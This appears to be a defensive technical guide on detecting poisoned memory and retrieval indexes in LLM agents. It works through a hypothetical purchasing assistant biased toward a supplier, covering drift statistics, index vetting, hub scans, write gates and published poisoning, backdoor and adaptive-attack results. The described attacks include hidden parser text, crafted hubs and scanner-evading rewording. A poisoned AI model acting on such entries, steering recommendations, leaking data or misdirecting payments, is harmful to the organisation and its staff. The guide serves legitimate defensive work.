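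This method is too slow to detect the effects of most individual chunks in the assistant's retrieval index. For a chunk with the average retrieval exposure of 0.0125%, detecting an effect on the share for Supplier S would take about 2,400 years.

However, the number of sessions needed depends heavily on which behaviour the team monitors. Suppose the assistant normally skips the three quotations in 0.5% of sessions, and a false record of a past order makes it skip them in half of the 2% of sessions that retrieve the record. The rate then triples to about 1.5%, which the team can detect in only about 1,200 sessions, or six days. For events this rare, an exact binomial calculation is safer than the formula. The team needs no statistics to detect a behaviour that should never occur, such as sending payment details to an unapproved address.

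The real figures will usually be worse than those in the table, because the formula treats the baseline as known exactly. If the team estimates the baseline from an earlier period as long as the test window, it needs about 15,000 sessions, or 75 days, in each period.

The formula also treats sessions as independent, although each employee tends to make similar requests across sessions. If each employee held ten sessions in the window and the correlation between those sessions were 0.1, the required number of sessions would rise by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$.

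### Using a cumulative-sum chart

A fixed-sample test gives one result, at the end of its window. Running it every morning on the data so far and stopping at the first significant result would raise the overall false-alarm rate well above 1%, because each extra look is another chance of a false alarm. Waiting until the window ends avoids this but can delay detection. If the note becomes active halfway through a 36-day window, the first window made up entirely of affected sessions ends 54 days later.

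A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is designed for continuous checking. It keeps a score that starts at zero and changes after every session:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t).$$

The step $w_t$ is $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ if the assistant recommended Supplier S in session $t$ and $\ln\big((1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\big)$ if it did not. With the rates above, each recommendation adds 0.174 and each session without one subtracts 0.010. The score cannot fall below zero, so months of normal behaviour cannot push it far down and delay detection of a later attack.

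On a normal day, the steps add up to about −0.17, so the score stays near zero. After the note takes effect, they add up to about +0.18 a day. The team raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. By the standard approximations, a threshold of about 6.4 gives an average of one false alarm in ten years, the same rate as the fixed test run in back-to-back windows. The average delay before a true alarm is then about 6,000 sessions, or 30 days.

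The chart reacts faster when the change is larger than expected. If the rate jumped to 8%, it would raise an alarm after about a week, while the fixed test would still run to the end of its window. But the chart's score rises on average only when the true rate is above about 5.5%, so a rarely retrieved note that raises the rate to 5.095% would hardly affect it. A chart tuned to that smaller change would still need years of data.

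### The simulated attack trajectories

These calculations assume that the rate rises once and stays up. Research at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary suggests that real attacks may be less regular. In an article carried by Stuff, the Regina researcher describes work with Hadis Karimipour of Calgary on 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks against LLM agents with memory. The simulations covered chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift, and the researchers examined how the agents behaved over time as well as whether the attacks succeeded.

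Some attacks were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks, in particular, could pass evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. The article doesn't report the step at which their effects appeared, or when chain poisoning or policy rewriting became distinguishable from normal behaviour.

The researchers also found "non-monotonic" patterns, in which an agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before the attack fully developed. A test that compares two dates could therefore sample the agent during a less worrying stage, and a CUSUM score that had started to rise could fall back to zero.

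The researchers conclude that security tests should follow an agent through a sequence of interactions. Their results support this but are a weak basis for designing a drift monitor. The article names no models and gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or number of harmless runs for comparison, so a team could not use it to set a window or a threshold. All 2,614 trajectories were attacks, whereas a company's counts would mix a few affected sessions with thousands of normal ones. A method that recognises an attack within one trajectory might miss one in those pooled counts.

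A backdoor also differs statistically from slow drift. The rate of bad behavior stays normal until the trigger appears and then jumps, so even a long window before the trigger contains no signal to accumulate.

### Drift without a poisoned entry

Behaviour can also drift without any single false or malicious entry in memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and by how long the attack takes to appear. It puts attacks that persist through a write to memory in a cross-session class, and groups threats with no discrete payload in a separate class with those hidden in the model's weights. Threats with no discrete payload may cause harm without a recognisable attack event.

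If Supplier S asks satisfied customers to report every successful delivery and other suppliers do not, the purchasing assistant's memory fills up with good experiences of Supplier S, and it recommends that supplier more often. Every report is true, so a reviewer who checked each entry for false claims or hidden commands would find nothing to remove. The *MemForm* benchmark includes a related attack, in which the attacker influences which experiences an agent retains. A drift chart could still show Supplier S's rising share, but someone would have to decide whether the company objects to it.

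Chu also offers a proof that a control at one layer of an agent has no power to detect an attack localised at another. This can hold only for attacks that leave the other layers' behaviour unchanged. A note that raises Supplier S's share of the agent's recommendations does change that behaviour, so the proof doesn't rule out detecting it by counting recommendations.

There is little experimental evidence on slow attacks. Chu's search, which ended in April 2026, found no benchmark for cross-session threats or for threats without a payload. *MemoryDojo*, released in November 2026, covers some cross-session threats. It runs sessions in order and alters only a tool result, leaving later requests and tool results unchanged, so any later effect must come through what the agent carries forward. However, the agent's memory starts empty, so the benchmark does not reproduce the large store of ordinary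 notes in which a company would have to detect drift.

No second person checked Chu's classification of the papers, but a separate review supports a similar conclusion. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and examined 22 attack studies with public materials more closely. Memory attacks were well represented, but persistent and long-horizon threats received less coverage. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes the studies they selected rather than the whole field.

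### Harmless causes of drift

A significant result means the rate has probably changed, but it does not identify the cause. The change in the main example is less than one percentage point, and many ordinary events could produce a change that large.

Changes in demand, such as seasonal ones, can cause drift without any poisoning. Suppose the assistant recommends Supplier S in 20% of furniture sessions and 3.3% of all others, and furniture makes up 10% of sessions. The overall rate is 5%. If an office move raises furniture's share to 16%, the overall rate rises to 6%, even though the rate for each kind of request hasn't changed.

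Counting furniture sessions separately removes this problem and can also speed up detection. If only furniture sessions retrieve the note, an overall $r$ of 2% means that 20% of furniture sessions retrieve it. The rate in furniture sessions would rise from 20% to 28%. The team would need about 350 of these sessions, which takes 18 days instead of 36.

A model update can suddenly change the assistant's preferences. To measure how much the update alone changes the rates, the team can run a fixed set of requests through the old and new models with the same approved memory snapshot. This is better than restarting the baseline after each update, which would hide any poison that was already active. The team should also pin the model version where it can, because if the provider changes the model without notice, the team may see only an unexplained jump.

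An agent's behaviour can change as its memory grows, even with the same model, the same requests and no attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested office assistants with eight memory designs to measure how the risk of leaking information changes as memory accumulates. Its "trigger-probe protocol" separates the effect of accumulation from the effect of changes in the stream of tasks. A team could do something similar by running the same requests against memory snapshots from different dates.

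Genuine personal preferences can have a similar effect. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tested seven models on 105 scenarios and found that stored traits such as impatience or concern about cost influenced tool calls to which they were irrelevant. An employee's preference for cheap stationery could lead the assistant to choose cheap safety equipment. If Supplier S were the cheapest vendor, its share would rise, and a monitor could mistake the increase for the effect of a planted preference.

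To control for both seasonal demand and model updates, a team can rerun a sample of each week's requests against the approved memory snapshot, using the current model and a test environment that cannot place orders. The live and repeated sessions then differ mainly in their memory, so if their results differ, the team has reason to inspect the memory. The reruns require extra model calls, and a difference could still come from a legitimate new note, such as one recording that the company has signed a contract with Supplier S.

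### Poison that drift tests miss

If the poisoned note was already active during the baseline period, the team would record 5.95% as normal and later see no drift. This is a serious risk when a company takes its baseline from a pilot and carries over the pilot's memory. A longer baseline would not help, because it would only measure the poisoned rate more precisely. The team has to vet the memory before taking the baseline, or compare the rates with an outside standard such as the supplier shares in its purchasing plan.

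Poisoning with a rare trigger is even harder to detect from drift, because an attacker who wants one large payment sent to the wrong account needs only one activation. Even a frequently retrieved entry causes no drift during the conditioning phase, so the 36 days in the main example start only when the note begins to influence sessions.

Other entries have no trigger phrase and influence ordinary requests. A drift test suits these entries better because they have more chances to affect the counts. Srivastava and He claim that their attack, which plants false records of past tasks, causes a "durable, trigger-free behavioral drift". But they reported numbers only for retrieval, so the size and duration of the drift are unknown.

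The team also doesn't know which behaviour an attacker will choose, so it has to test many. If it tests 50 suppliers at 1% significance and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per window is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.02% for each supplier. For a supplier with the same 5% baseline as Supplier S, the sessions needed then rise from 7,300 to about 12,800, or 64 days. Splitting each supplier's count by product category would multiply the number of tests. A team therefore does better to choose a short list of costly behaviours before it looks at the data, and to treat anything else that stands out as a reason to investigate.

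### When drift detection is useful

Drift detection is worth running because it takes few resources and can reveal entries that content filters miss, such as the note about Supplier S. The method suits agents with heavy traffic and a few important actions that are easy to count. A company with 20,000 sessions a day could detect the 5.95% rate in less than a day if its baseline were accurate, but the poisoning would have altered about 70 sessions by then.

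It can also put an upper bound on unnoticed steady harm. If the assistant recommended Supplier S in exactly 5% of 7,300 sessions, the upper 99% confidence limit on that rate would be about 5.6%. Assuming the baseline was clean and demand had not changed, a steady bias toward Supplier S would probably have altered no more than about 45 of those sessions. This bound does not cover an attack that has yet to activate.

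After an alarm, the last time the CUSUM score was at zero is a rough estimate of when the behaviour changed. The team can then use the retrieval log to find entries that the assistant began to retrieve around that date, and the write log to trace where they came from. These entries may have been written much earlier, so a search limited to recent notes could miss them. Any rollback should wait until the team knows when the poisoned entry was written, because the last snapshot before the drift began may already contain it.

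## Vetting a retrieval index before release

Restoring a snapshot after an attack helps only if the snapshot itself is clean, and drift monitoring is far too slow to establish that for most of the purchasing assistant's 40,000 chunks. The company can instead inspect the whole index before release, in this order:

1. Admit documents by owner and permission.
2. Compare the text a person sees with the text the parser extracts.
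3. Scan for instructions in documents that should contain only data.
4. Look for contradictions, near-duplicates and coordinated entries.
5. Look for embedding outliers and for hubs, which are chunks close to an unusually wide range of queries.
6. Run the expected queries and rank the chunks by retrieval exposure.
7. Replay tasks without the most exposed chunks.
8. Freeze and hash the snapshot.

Most published defences for retrieval run when the system answers a question, but a team can run several of them before release on the results of the queries it expects.

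### Why scan every chunk

Suppose an attacker has planted five chunks among the 40,000. If a reviewer reads 1,000 chunks at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the five is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{40{,}000}\right)^5 \approx 0.12.$$

For a 90% chance, the reviewer would have to read nearly 14,800 chunks.

Suppose a scanner has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On average it flags four of the poisoned chunks and about 400 harmless ones. Only 1% of the flagged chunks are poisoned, which would be a poor rate for an alarm that employees have to answer every day, but reviewers go through this list only once per snapshot. At two minutes a chunk, 404 chunks take about 13 hours, compared with 33 hours for the random sample of 1,000.

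A runtime alarm with the same precision would create review work every day. The assistant retrieves about 1,000 chunks a day (200 sessions with five chunks each), so flagging 1% of them would raise ten alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. When vetting the index for the next release, reviewers need to read only the flagged chunks that are new or have changed.

The 80% recall is an average and doesn't show how often the scanner misses a whole attack. Chunks from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so the scanner may catch all five or miss all five. In that case, it would miss the whole attack 20% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would miss all five chunks only about once in 3,000 attacks.

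### Admitting sources by owner and permission

The first check is whether every indexed item has a recorded owner, approval status, review date and source system, which requires no analysis of the text. Ugochukwu (2026) recommends attaching these records to each item in *The AI Memory Security Blueprint*, an opinion article for developers. The search software may not keep them. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriShieldRAG* that FAISS, a widely used search library, does not track who owns a document or who may write to the index.

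The purchasing team can also define what each type of source has authority to state. The legal department can state company policy. A supplier can describe only its own products and prices, so a supplier's product sheet that names the company's preferred vendor goes to a reviewer.

This step removes forgotten documents from the pilot and files from accounts that should never have had upload rights. It would have stopped the false policies in *The Misattribution Gap*, unless the attacker had used an approved account. It doesn't catch false content from an approved owner. The team can measure the rule's coverage, but the rule has no detection rate. If 1,200 of the 40,000 chunks have no known owner, they stay out of the index until somebody claims them.

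### Comparing visible text with extracted text

A parser reads a file's internal structure, so it can extract text that no reader would see, such as white letters on a white page, comments or hidden layers. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Noma in which one shared document with hidden instructions led Google's Gemini search to leak private emails and files. Mohanty and colleagues cite separate work showing that malicious content can enter through the parsing tools without anyone editing the collection.

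To find such text, the team renders each page as an image, runs character recognition on it and compares the result with the parser's output. Passages that appear only in the parser's output may be hidden. Passages that appear only in the image matter too. If the parser drops a "superseded" stamp from a scanned contract, the assistant will treat the contract as current.

Unlike a content filter, this comparison does not depend on the attacker's wording, so it can find a hidden false fact as easily as a hidden command. It misses any poisoned text that is visible on the page, even a sentence on page 90 of a catalogue that nobody reads. Text recognition errors and image descriptions for blind readers will cause false alarms.

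The comparison's performance depends on the company's file formats and parser, so the team should measure it on its own documents. The team can hide harmless marker phrases in 50 files, using several methods, and count how many the comparison finds. The test must use the same parser version as the real pipeline. Even if the comparison finds all 50, its true miss rate for such files could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

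### Scanning for instructions inside data

The next scan searches for text addressed to an AI system and for instructions to remember, prefer or send something. The team needs different rules for different sources, because purchasing policies consist largely of instructions ("obtain three quotations"), while instructions on ranking suppliers would be unusual in a printer's product sheet.

Such a scan finds crude attacks much more reliably than subtle ones. The best filter in the tests by Dash and colleagues missed more than half of the attacks written to look like ordinary content. *MemPoison* similarly reports that checks for admitting or refusing entries mainly stop the most visible poison, and do worse on entries that cause harm only in combination or after a trigger.

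Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, are not worth adding for this kind of poison. According to Mohanty and colleagues, perplexity scored an AUROC of 0.25 and 0.12 on two datasets in the original PoisonedRAG tests, worse than chance. A language model had written the poisoned texts, so they read more smoothly than many genuine ones. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried two perplexity thresholds on one of these datasets, and both missed every poisoned text.

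### Finding near-duplicates and contradictions

An attacker who wants to fill several of the five places in a search result needs several chunks with the same message. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, so it removed none of the PoisonedRAG texts, which the attackers had generated separately. Comparing embeddings can find texts that differ in wording but are close in meaning.

TrustRAG, from Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, applies this idea to the results of each query. It first sorts the retrieved texts into two clusters and removes a cluster if its members are suspiciously alike. To avoid discarding good documents, it also checks how much wording they share. In a second stage, a language model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining texts and discards those that conflict. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1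 8B across three public datasets:

| Poisoned texts among the five retrieved | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70–81% | 47–50% | 9–18% |
| Two to five | 93–99% | 2–19% | 1–8% |

Clustering does little against a single poisoned text, because there is no near-duplicate to group it with. The second stage compensates for much of this weakness, but the test questions were about public facts, and the model could answer 38–75% of them without any documents. The end date of the company's contract with Supplier R isn't in any public model's training data, so the second stage would probably help the purchasing assistant much less.

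Genuine documents also share text. Dozens of contracts may contain the same delivery clause, and deleting them as duplicates would damage the index. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) criticises existing defences for this, because their aggressive filtering may discard relevant content when there is little poison. A near-duplicate group should therefore go to a reviewer, who can check whether its documents come from different owners.

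Contradictions are harder to search for because 40,000 chunks form about 800 million possible pairs. Comparing only chunks that the same query retrieves makes the job manageable. If the team runs 2,000 expected queries and takes the top ten results for each, a language model has at most 90,000 pairs to check. Ten results are better than the usual five because poisoned chunks may have pushed the genuine one down to sixth place.

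*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses contradictions to filter retrieved documents at answer time. When chunks disagree about a contract during vetting, the team can ask its owner which version is right. The team should not decide by majority, because an attacker can plant several chunks that contradict one genuine clause. Checking for contradictions misses any false claim that nothing else in the index contradicts.

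### Coordinated entries

Poisoned entries may also reveal themselves by how they arrived. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, presented a method at an ICML 2026 workshop that ignores the text at first and looks at the records attached to each retrieved entry. The records contain the writer, the time of writing and a context tag, such as the session in which someone wrote the entry. For a batch of $k$ retrieved entries, the method computes

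$$\phi_{\text{time}} = \frac{\text{pairs written close together in time}}{k(k-1)/2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{writer}} = 1 - \frac{\text{different writers}}{k}, \qquad \phi_{\text{tag}} = \frac{\text{entries sharing the commonest tag}}{k}.$$

A simple statistical model combines the three numbers into a score. If the score is below the threshold, a language model examines the entries one by one.

In the presentation's example, the system retrieves four entries. One writer created three of them within four seconds in the same session, and the fourth is an old encyclopaedia entry. Three of the six pairs are close in time (0.50), the four entries have two writers (0.50), and three of the four share a tag (0.75). The combined score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78.

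If four entries have different writers, dates and tags and only one is poisoned, the values are 0, 0 and 0.25, the same as if all four were harmless. No threshold can separate the two cases, because the method measures relations between entries and a single poisoned entry has no other poisoned entry to be related to. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore exclude single entries from the method's scope.

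Across 48 test settings, MemShield detected 99% of the coordinated batches and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the clean ones. The language model alone detected only 38%. Detection rose with the number of poisoned entries, from 73% with two to 93% with three and 100% with four or more. It fell to 73% when attackers disguised the writers, 87% when they disguised the timing, and 47% when they disguised all three signals. Each setting had only 30 clean and 60 poisoned batches, and in 23 of the 48 the false-positive rate exceeded the 10% target.

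The purchasing team could run the method on the results of its expected queries. But if its document pipeline imports a supplier's catalogue overnight under one account, four chunks from that catalogue score 1, 0.75 and 1, which looks more coordinated than the attack in the example. To reduce this problem, the records would have to contain the original author and date of change. Even then, one supplier writes its whole catalogue, so the method is better suited to documents that many employees upload than to bulk imports.

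### Outliers and hubs

An outlier check looks for chunks whose embeddings lie far from the rest. It might find the planted examples in AgentPoison, which are designed to sit in a separate region, but it is a poor defence against poison that resembles an ordinary question and answer. In one TriShieldRAG test, the outlier check gave all 500 poisoned texts a score of zero.

Hubs are the opposite problem, because they lie close to many queries. Some occur naturally, but an attacker can also create one. Habler and colleagues describe earlier work in which a single planted item became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 image searches.

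Their scanner runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears among the 20 nearest. If $h_i$ is that rate for item $i$, the basic score is

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \operatorname{median}(h)}{\operatorname{MAD}(h)},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from the median. (The usual version also multiplies the MAD by a constant.) A few extreme hubs barely change a median, whereas they would distort an average. The scanner also checks whether an item's hits are spread over unrelated topics, since a genuine document on chairs should appear mainly in searches about furniture.

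Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. They found nine of the ten by reviewing the top 0.2% of items, and all ten by reviewing the top 0.4%. In the purchasing assistant's index, that would mean reviewing 80 or 160 chunks. The false-alarm rate also looks manageable. Of a million ordinary web passages, 99.9% scored 5.0 or less and none of those flagged scored above 10, while the planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17.

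A scan of the whole index can miss a hub that targets one topic. In one test, the index contained 15 harmless hubs. Harmless hubs filled all ten places on the review list, and the scan found none of the ten malicious hubs aimed at particular topics. Scans that used only queries from each hub's target topic found all ten, so the purchasing team should run separate scans with furniture, electronics and payment questions.

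The researchers optimised the planted hub embeddings directly, without writing corresponding text. In a document index, the team can remove such entries by discarding the stored embeddings and recomputing them from the approved text. Mohanty and colleagues embedded about 1,000 passages a second; at that rate, 40,000 chunks would take about 40 seconds. An attacker who can submit only documents would have to write a text whose embedding is a hub, which is harder than optimising an embedding directly.

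### Ranking chunks by retrieval exposure

A chunk aimed at one important question is neither an outlier nor a hub. To find out which chunks will reach the assistant, the team runs the queries it expects from employees, using the released system's search settings. It then ranks the chunks by how often they appear in the results, and someone reads the top-ranked ones.

This ranking greatly reduces how much a reviewer has to read. Every query returns five chunks, so the exposures of all 40,000 chunks add up to 500%, and at most 500 chunks can have an exposure of 1% or more. Reading those chunks covers everything that at least 1% of queries retrieve, regardless of its source or whether the scanners flagged it.

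Like the hub scan, the ranking should be run separately for each topic. A poisoned chunk that appears for 40% of furniture requests has an overall exposure of only 2% if furniture makes up 5% of requests. In the overall ranking, it would fall well below the company's standard terms of purchase, which appear for 15% of requests, but it would be near the top of the furniture ranking.

A random sample of queries also often misses rare ones. A question that makes up one in 5,000 requests has about a 33% chance of appearing in a sample of 2,000. The team should add questions for which a wrong answer could be costly, such as those about a supplier's new bank details or a department's spending limit, even if employees seldom ask them. Poison that activates only with an unusual trigger phrase will still have almost no exposure in this test.

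### Replaying tasks without the exposed chunks

Exposure measures how often a chunk reaches the model, but not whether it changes what the model does. To test that, the team runs the same task with and without the chunk. Ahad and colleagues used this method to find the responsible document in most of the usable cases they tested.

Suppose the team selects the 200 most worrying chunks, finds ten tasks that retrieve each one, and runs each task three times with that chunk removed. That makes 6,000 runs, plus at most another 6,000 with the full index for comparison. If each run takes 30 seconds and 20 can run at once, all 12,000 take five hours.

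Testing all five retrieved chunks three times in each live session would add 15 runs while an employee waited. At 200 sessions a day, that would be 3,000 runs daily, and in four days the company would do more runs than the release test requires. DriftGuard avoids this delay by predicting the result of a replay, but a team preparing a release has time to run the replays.

The team has to account for ordinary variation before it attributes a changed answer to a chunk. In a pilot test with ten questions, Mohanty and colleagues got attack success rates between 40% and 70% from identical inputs. With 100 questions, the results varied by at most 2.3 percentage points. Testing the full index twice shows how much the assistant's answers change when no chunk is removed.

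Removing a chunk also lets the sixth-ranked chunk into the results. If an attacker has planted several chunks on one topic, the new one may be poisoned too, leaving the recommendation unchanged. The team should therefore remove whole groups, such as all near-duplicates or everything from one source.

Removal is more useful against a chunk that misleads only when combined with genuine evidence. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tests defences with passages designed to work this way. A scanner that checks such a passage alone may find nothing wrong, but if the task retrieves both the passage and the genuine evidence, removing the passage should change the answer.

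RAGForensics, the system in the traceback study by Zhang and colleagues, repeats the search to catch poisoned texts that replace the ones it removes. Given a question and a wrong answer, a language model judges whether each retrieved text pushes towards that answer. The system removes the texts that do and retrieves again until it has five judged harmless. Against three attacks on three datasets, it classified 97.4–99.6% of texts correctly.

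RAGForensics needs a wrong answer to trace. During vetting, the team can look for one by asking questions with known answers, such as a contract's end date, and then trace any errors. If an error persists after the flagged texts are removed, it probably came from the model. The system does not handle attacks that cause random errors instead of a chosen answer. It also checks only whether a text supports the answer reported as wrong, not whether that answer is actually wrong, so a mistake in the team's answer list would lead it to flag a genuine contract.

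An influential chunk, such as a price list, is not necessarily a bad one, so someone still has to check it against its source.

### Freezing and hashing the snapshot

The team now freezes the tested index. It hashes each chunk together with its embedding and source record, then hashes the full list. At the next release, the team can compare the individual hashes to find which chunks have changed. Lin and colleagues note that restoring a whole snapshot does not require knowing how each entry was derived, so it is a useful fallback when provenance is incomplete.

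The snapshot should also include the versions of the parser and the embedding model, and the search settings. Changing a setting that affects search speed after approval can invalidate the tests. Large indexes often use approximate search, which saves time by examining only part of the index. Mohanty and colleagues found that their fastest setting returned only 72% of the passages that an exhaustive search would find. If the search still finds the poison, one poisoned text among five would then make up about 26% of the retrieved evidence instead of 20%. In their tests on one dataset, the system's trust ranking began to favour poison at about 21%.

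Before freezing the index, the team should check that a sample of the stored embeddings match their texts. Mohanty and colleagues did this because a shift of one position while joining files would make the index return the wrong passages without an error message.

The hashes reveal later changes, but not poison that was already in the index when the team approved it.

### Defences tested against attackers who knew them

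Published detection rates usually come from attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. TriShieldRAG shows how uninformative such rates can be. Its scanner checks documents as they enter the index, and two more checks run at answer time. On 2.68 million passages, the full system cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%, with the scanner responsible for almost all of the reduction.

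Mohanty and colleagues then assumed an attacker who had read the scanner's specification. This attacker changed only the documents' formatting and kept the false passages. All 500 poisoned texts passed the scanner, and the attack succeeded for 62% of questions, compared with 56% without a defence.

One of the later checks looked for agreement among three language models from different companies. When all five retrieved texts were poisoned, the models' agreement score was 0.96 and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The models had all been given the same false evidence, so their agreement did little to show that an answer was correct.

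The table also includes RobustRAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), and an attention-based filter from *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025).

| Source | Defence | Result when the attack took the defence into account |
|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | Scanner and two later checks | 62% attack success, against 56% undefended |
| *Through the Stealth Lens* | Filter based on the model's attention | Up to 35% attack success, 22% on average |
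| Zhou and colleagues | TrustRAG | 1–9% attack success with more varied poisoned texts |
| *ReliabilityRAG* | Contradiction check | More poison got through, but it did less harm |
| Zhang and colleagues | RAGForensics | 96.4–100% of texts classified correctly |
| Xiang and colleagues | RobustRAG | Correct answers guaranteed for 38% of questions on one dataset |

TrustRAG and RAGForensics performed well against informed attackers, but the developers of each defence also designed the attacks against it. An outsider with more time might find a stronger attack. Habler and colleagues leave informed attackers to future work, so their hub scanner has no comparable result.

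*ReliabilityRAG* and RobustRAG both describe their defences as provably robust. RobustRAG answers the question separately from small groups of passages, then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one group. Its guarantee comes from a mathematical analysis of the worst case, so it covers every attacker within its limits, including one who knows the whole system, and does not depend on which attacks the researchers thought of. On RealtimeQA, a set of current-events questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct. Their main tests allowed one bad passage among ten.

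This guarantee would not cover the purchasing assistant if an attacker planted enough chunks to fill all five places. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that useful passages have to outnumber malicious ones. A contract clause that appears in only one chunk cannot win such a vote either. RobustRAG also leaves the poisoned chunks in the index, so it is best seen as protection against the few that vetting misses. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it took about 12 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

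Defences can also introduce errors. With no poison present, TriShieldRAG's last check discarded a genuine document for 11 of 100 questions. *Prevented is Not Protected* criticises the usual practice of counting how many known attacks a defence stops, and records matched answers for each query so that researchers can also see the errors the defence introduces. A purchasing team can check for such errors by running its known-answer questions before and after it removes chunks.

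### A false fact from an approved source

Suppose Supplier S's official product sheet falsely claims that a chair has a fire-safety certificate. The supplier is on the approved list, and the text is visible on the page and contains no instructions. No other document mentions the certificate, so none contradicts the claim, and the chunk's embedding and exposure are those of an ordinary product sheet. A replay shows that removing the chunk changes the recommendation, but removing a true claim would do the same. The hash can then confirm only that the chunk, including the false claim, has not changed.

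A small change to a genuine document can be just as hard to detect. Mohanty and colleagues describe a separate system, RAGShield, built to detect when insiders alter numbers, such as changing a tax deduction from \$15,000 to \$15,500. Edits of this kind left the similarity between old and new embeddings above 0.999, so no check based on embeddings would detect them. RAGShield instead extracts the numbers and compares them with several independent records and with a calendar of when legitimate updates should occur.

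The purchasing team can do this by hand for the facts that would do the most harm if they were wrong. It can compare bank details with the accounts system, contract dates with the signed originals, and safety certificates with the records of the body that issued them. Some claims have no such record. If Supplier S promises delivery in two days, the company can check this only after it has placed some orders.

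## Setting rules for what an agent may write to memory

An approved snapshot describes the memory only on the day of release. If the purchasing assistant starts with 3,000 vetted notes and saves one per session, it will have added 3,000 unvetted notes after 15 days. The team can't read those notes before release, but it can decide by then what the assistant may store, test those rules, and build them into a write gate that checks every write.

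The gate has to cover every way the assistant's software writes notes, including edits to old entries and the memory system's own merges. A merged note can repeat a supplier's claim without its source. A gate directly in front of the store checks all of these writes. An installation script that edits the memory files bypasses the gate, so the team also has to restrict access to the files.

### Restrictions and their costs

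The most restrictive rule is to give the agent no writable memory. Employees can still keep a file of company preferences, which the team vets with the rest of the snapshot. But the assistant learns nothing from past orders, and it won't use a new delivery address until someone edits the file. The restriction would matter little for an agent that only answers questions from manuals.

If users must confirm each note, the assistant can still propose notes. Reviewing 200 notes a day at 30 seconds each would take employees 100 minutes, and people who approve dozens of harmless notes may stop reading them. A scheduled task has no user to ask. The employee comparing printers may also not know whether the company prefers Supplier S, so the gate should send such a note to the purchasing department, along with the product sheet it came from.

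The company can also keep notes based on outside text in a separate store, which the assistant searches only for things like product details. The assistant then doesn't see a supplier's claims when it answers questions about company policy. But it also misses useful information when a request needs notes from both stores, such as whether a new chair meets the company's safety rules.

Separate stores depend on provenance labels, and the labels have to survive summarising. In *The Misattribution Gap*, summaries counted as internal and lost their warning. A cautious rule gives each summary the lowest trust level of any source in the context. SENTINEL, a defence in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), uses similar labels, adapted from methods for tracing untrusted input through ordinary software. The drawback of the cautious rule is that one low-trust source makes the whole summary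 low-trust. If four in five purchasing sessions include a supplier's page, four in five summaries become low-trust, including what the employee said about delivery. Summarising the employee's messages and the supplier's pages in separate model calls would avoid much of this, but it requires an extra call.

Labels can also make an agent more useful. *MemGuard* (2026) stores each memory entry with a verifier's scores, usage statistics and links to conflicting records, and uses these labels to rank, merge and retire entries. In all 16 comparisons, it beat the strongest earlier memory method tested, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Using the verifier only once, as a filter, produced a smaller gain. The tests measured task success, not resistance to attack.

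Expiry limits how long a poisoned entry can work, but it also deletes correct preferences that employees then have to repeat. A 14-day limit would have removed the note on Supplier S before the chair request three weeks later. The expiry period should start when the gate admits the entry, because if each retrieval restarted it, a frequently retrieved poisoned entry would never expire. As Dong and colleagues point out, expiry does not stop an attacker who plants the entry just before the victim's request.

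Another rule is to let the agent store facts but not instructions. The assistant could store a chair's price but not a rule about where to buy chairs. It would also be unable to store useful working rules, such as which form to use for orders from abroad. And an attacker can reword an instruction as a fact. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested emails that ordered the agent to copy an outsider into correspondence, and politer emails that introduced the outsider as a new colleague. The PromptArmor filter flagged 85% of the attacks written as orders and 6% of those written as descriptions. However, descriptions were much less effective at getting agents to exceed limits their users had set.

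The last restriction applies when the assistant acts. Low-trust entries may not authorise consequential actions, such as a payment, a change of bank details or a message to a new recipient. The software that carries out the tool call checks the account or address against an approved list and asks an employee about any that isn't listed. This check doesn't depend on recognising poisoned entries, so an attacker gains nothing by wording them more convincingly. It does delay genuine changes, and it doesn't protect advice. A poisoned entry could still lead the assistant to recommend Supplier S for the chairs, because recommendations don't need authorisation.

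### Attacks on a memory with genuine entries

Entries already in memory may offer some protection. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested this with MINJA, an attack that plants false records through ordinary requests. The target was a health-records agent with one memory shared by its staff users, and the attacker wanted it to return one patient's data when asked about another. The researchers compared an empty memory with one holding six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

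| Model | Empty memory, 3 entries retrieved | Genuine entries, 3 retrieved | Genuine entries, 5 retrieved | Genuine entries, 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6% | 20% | 38% |
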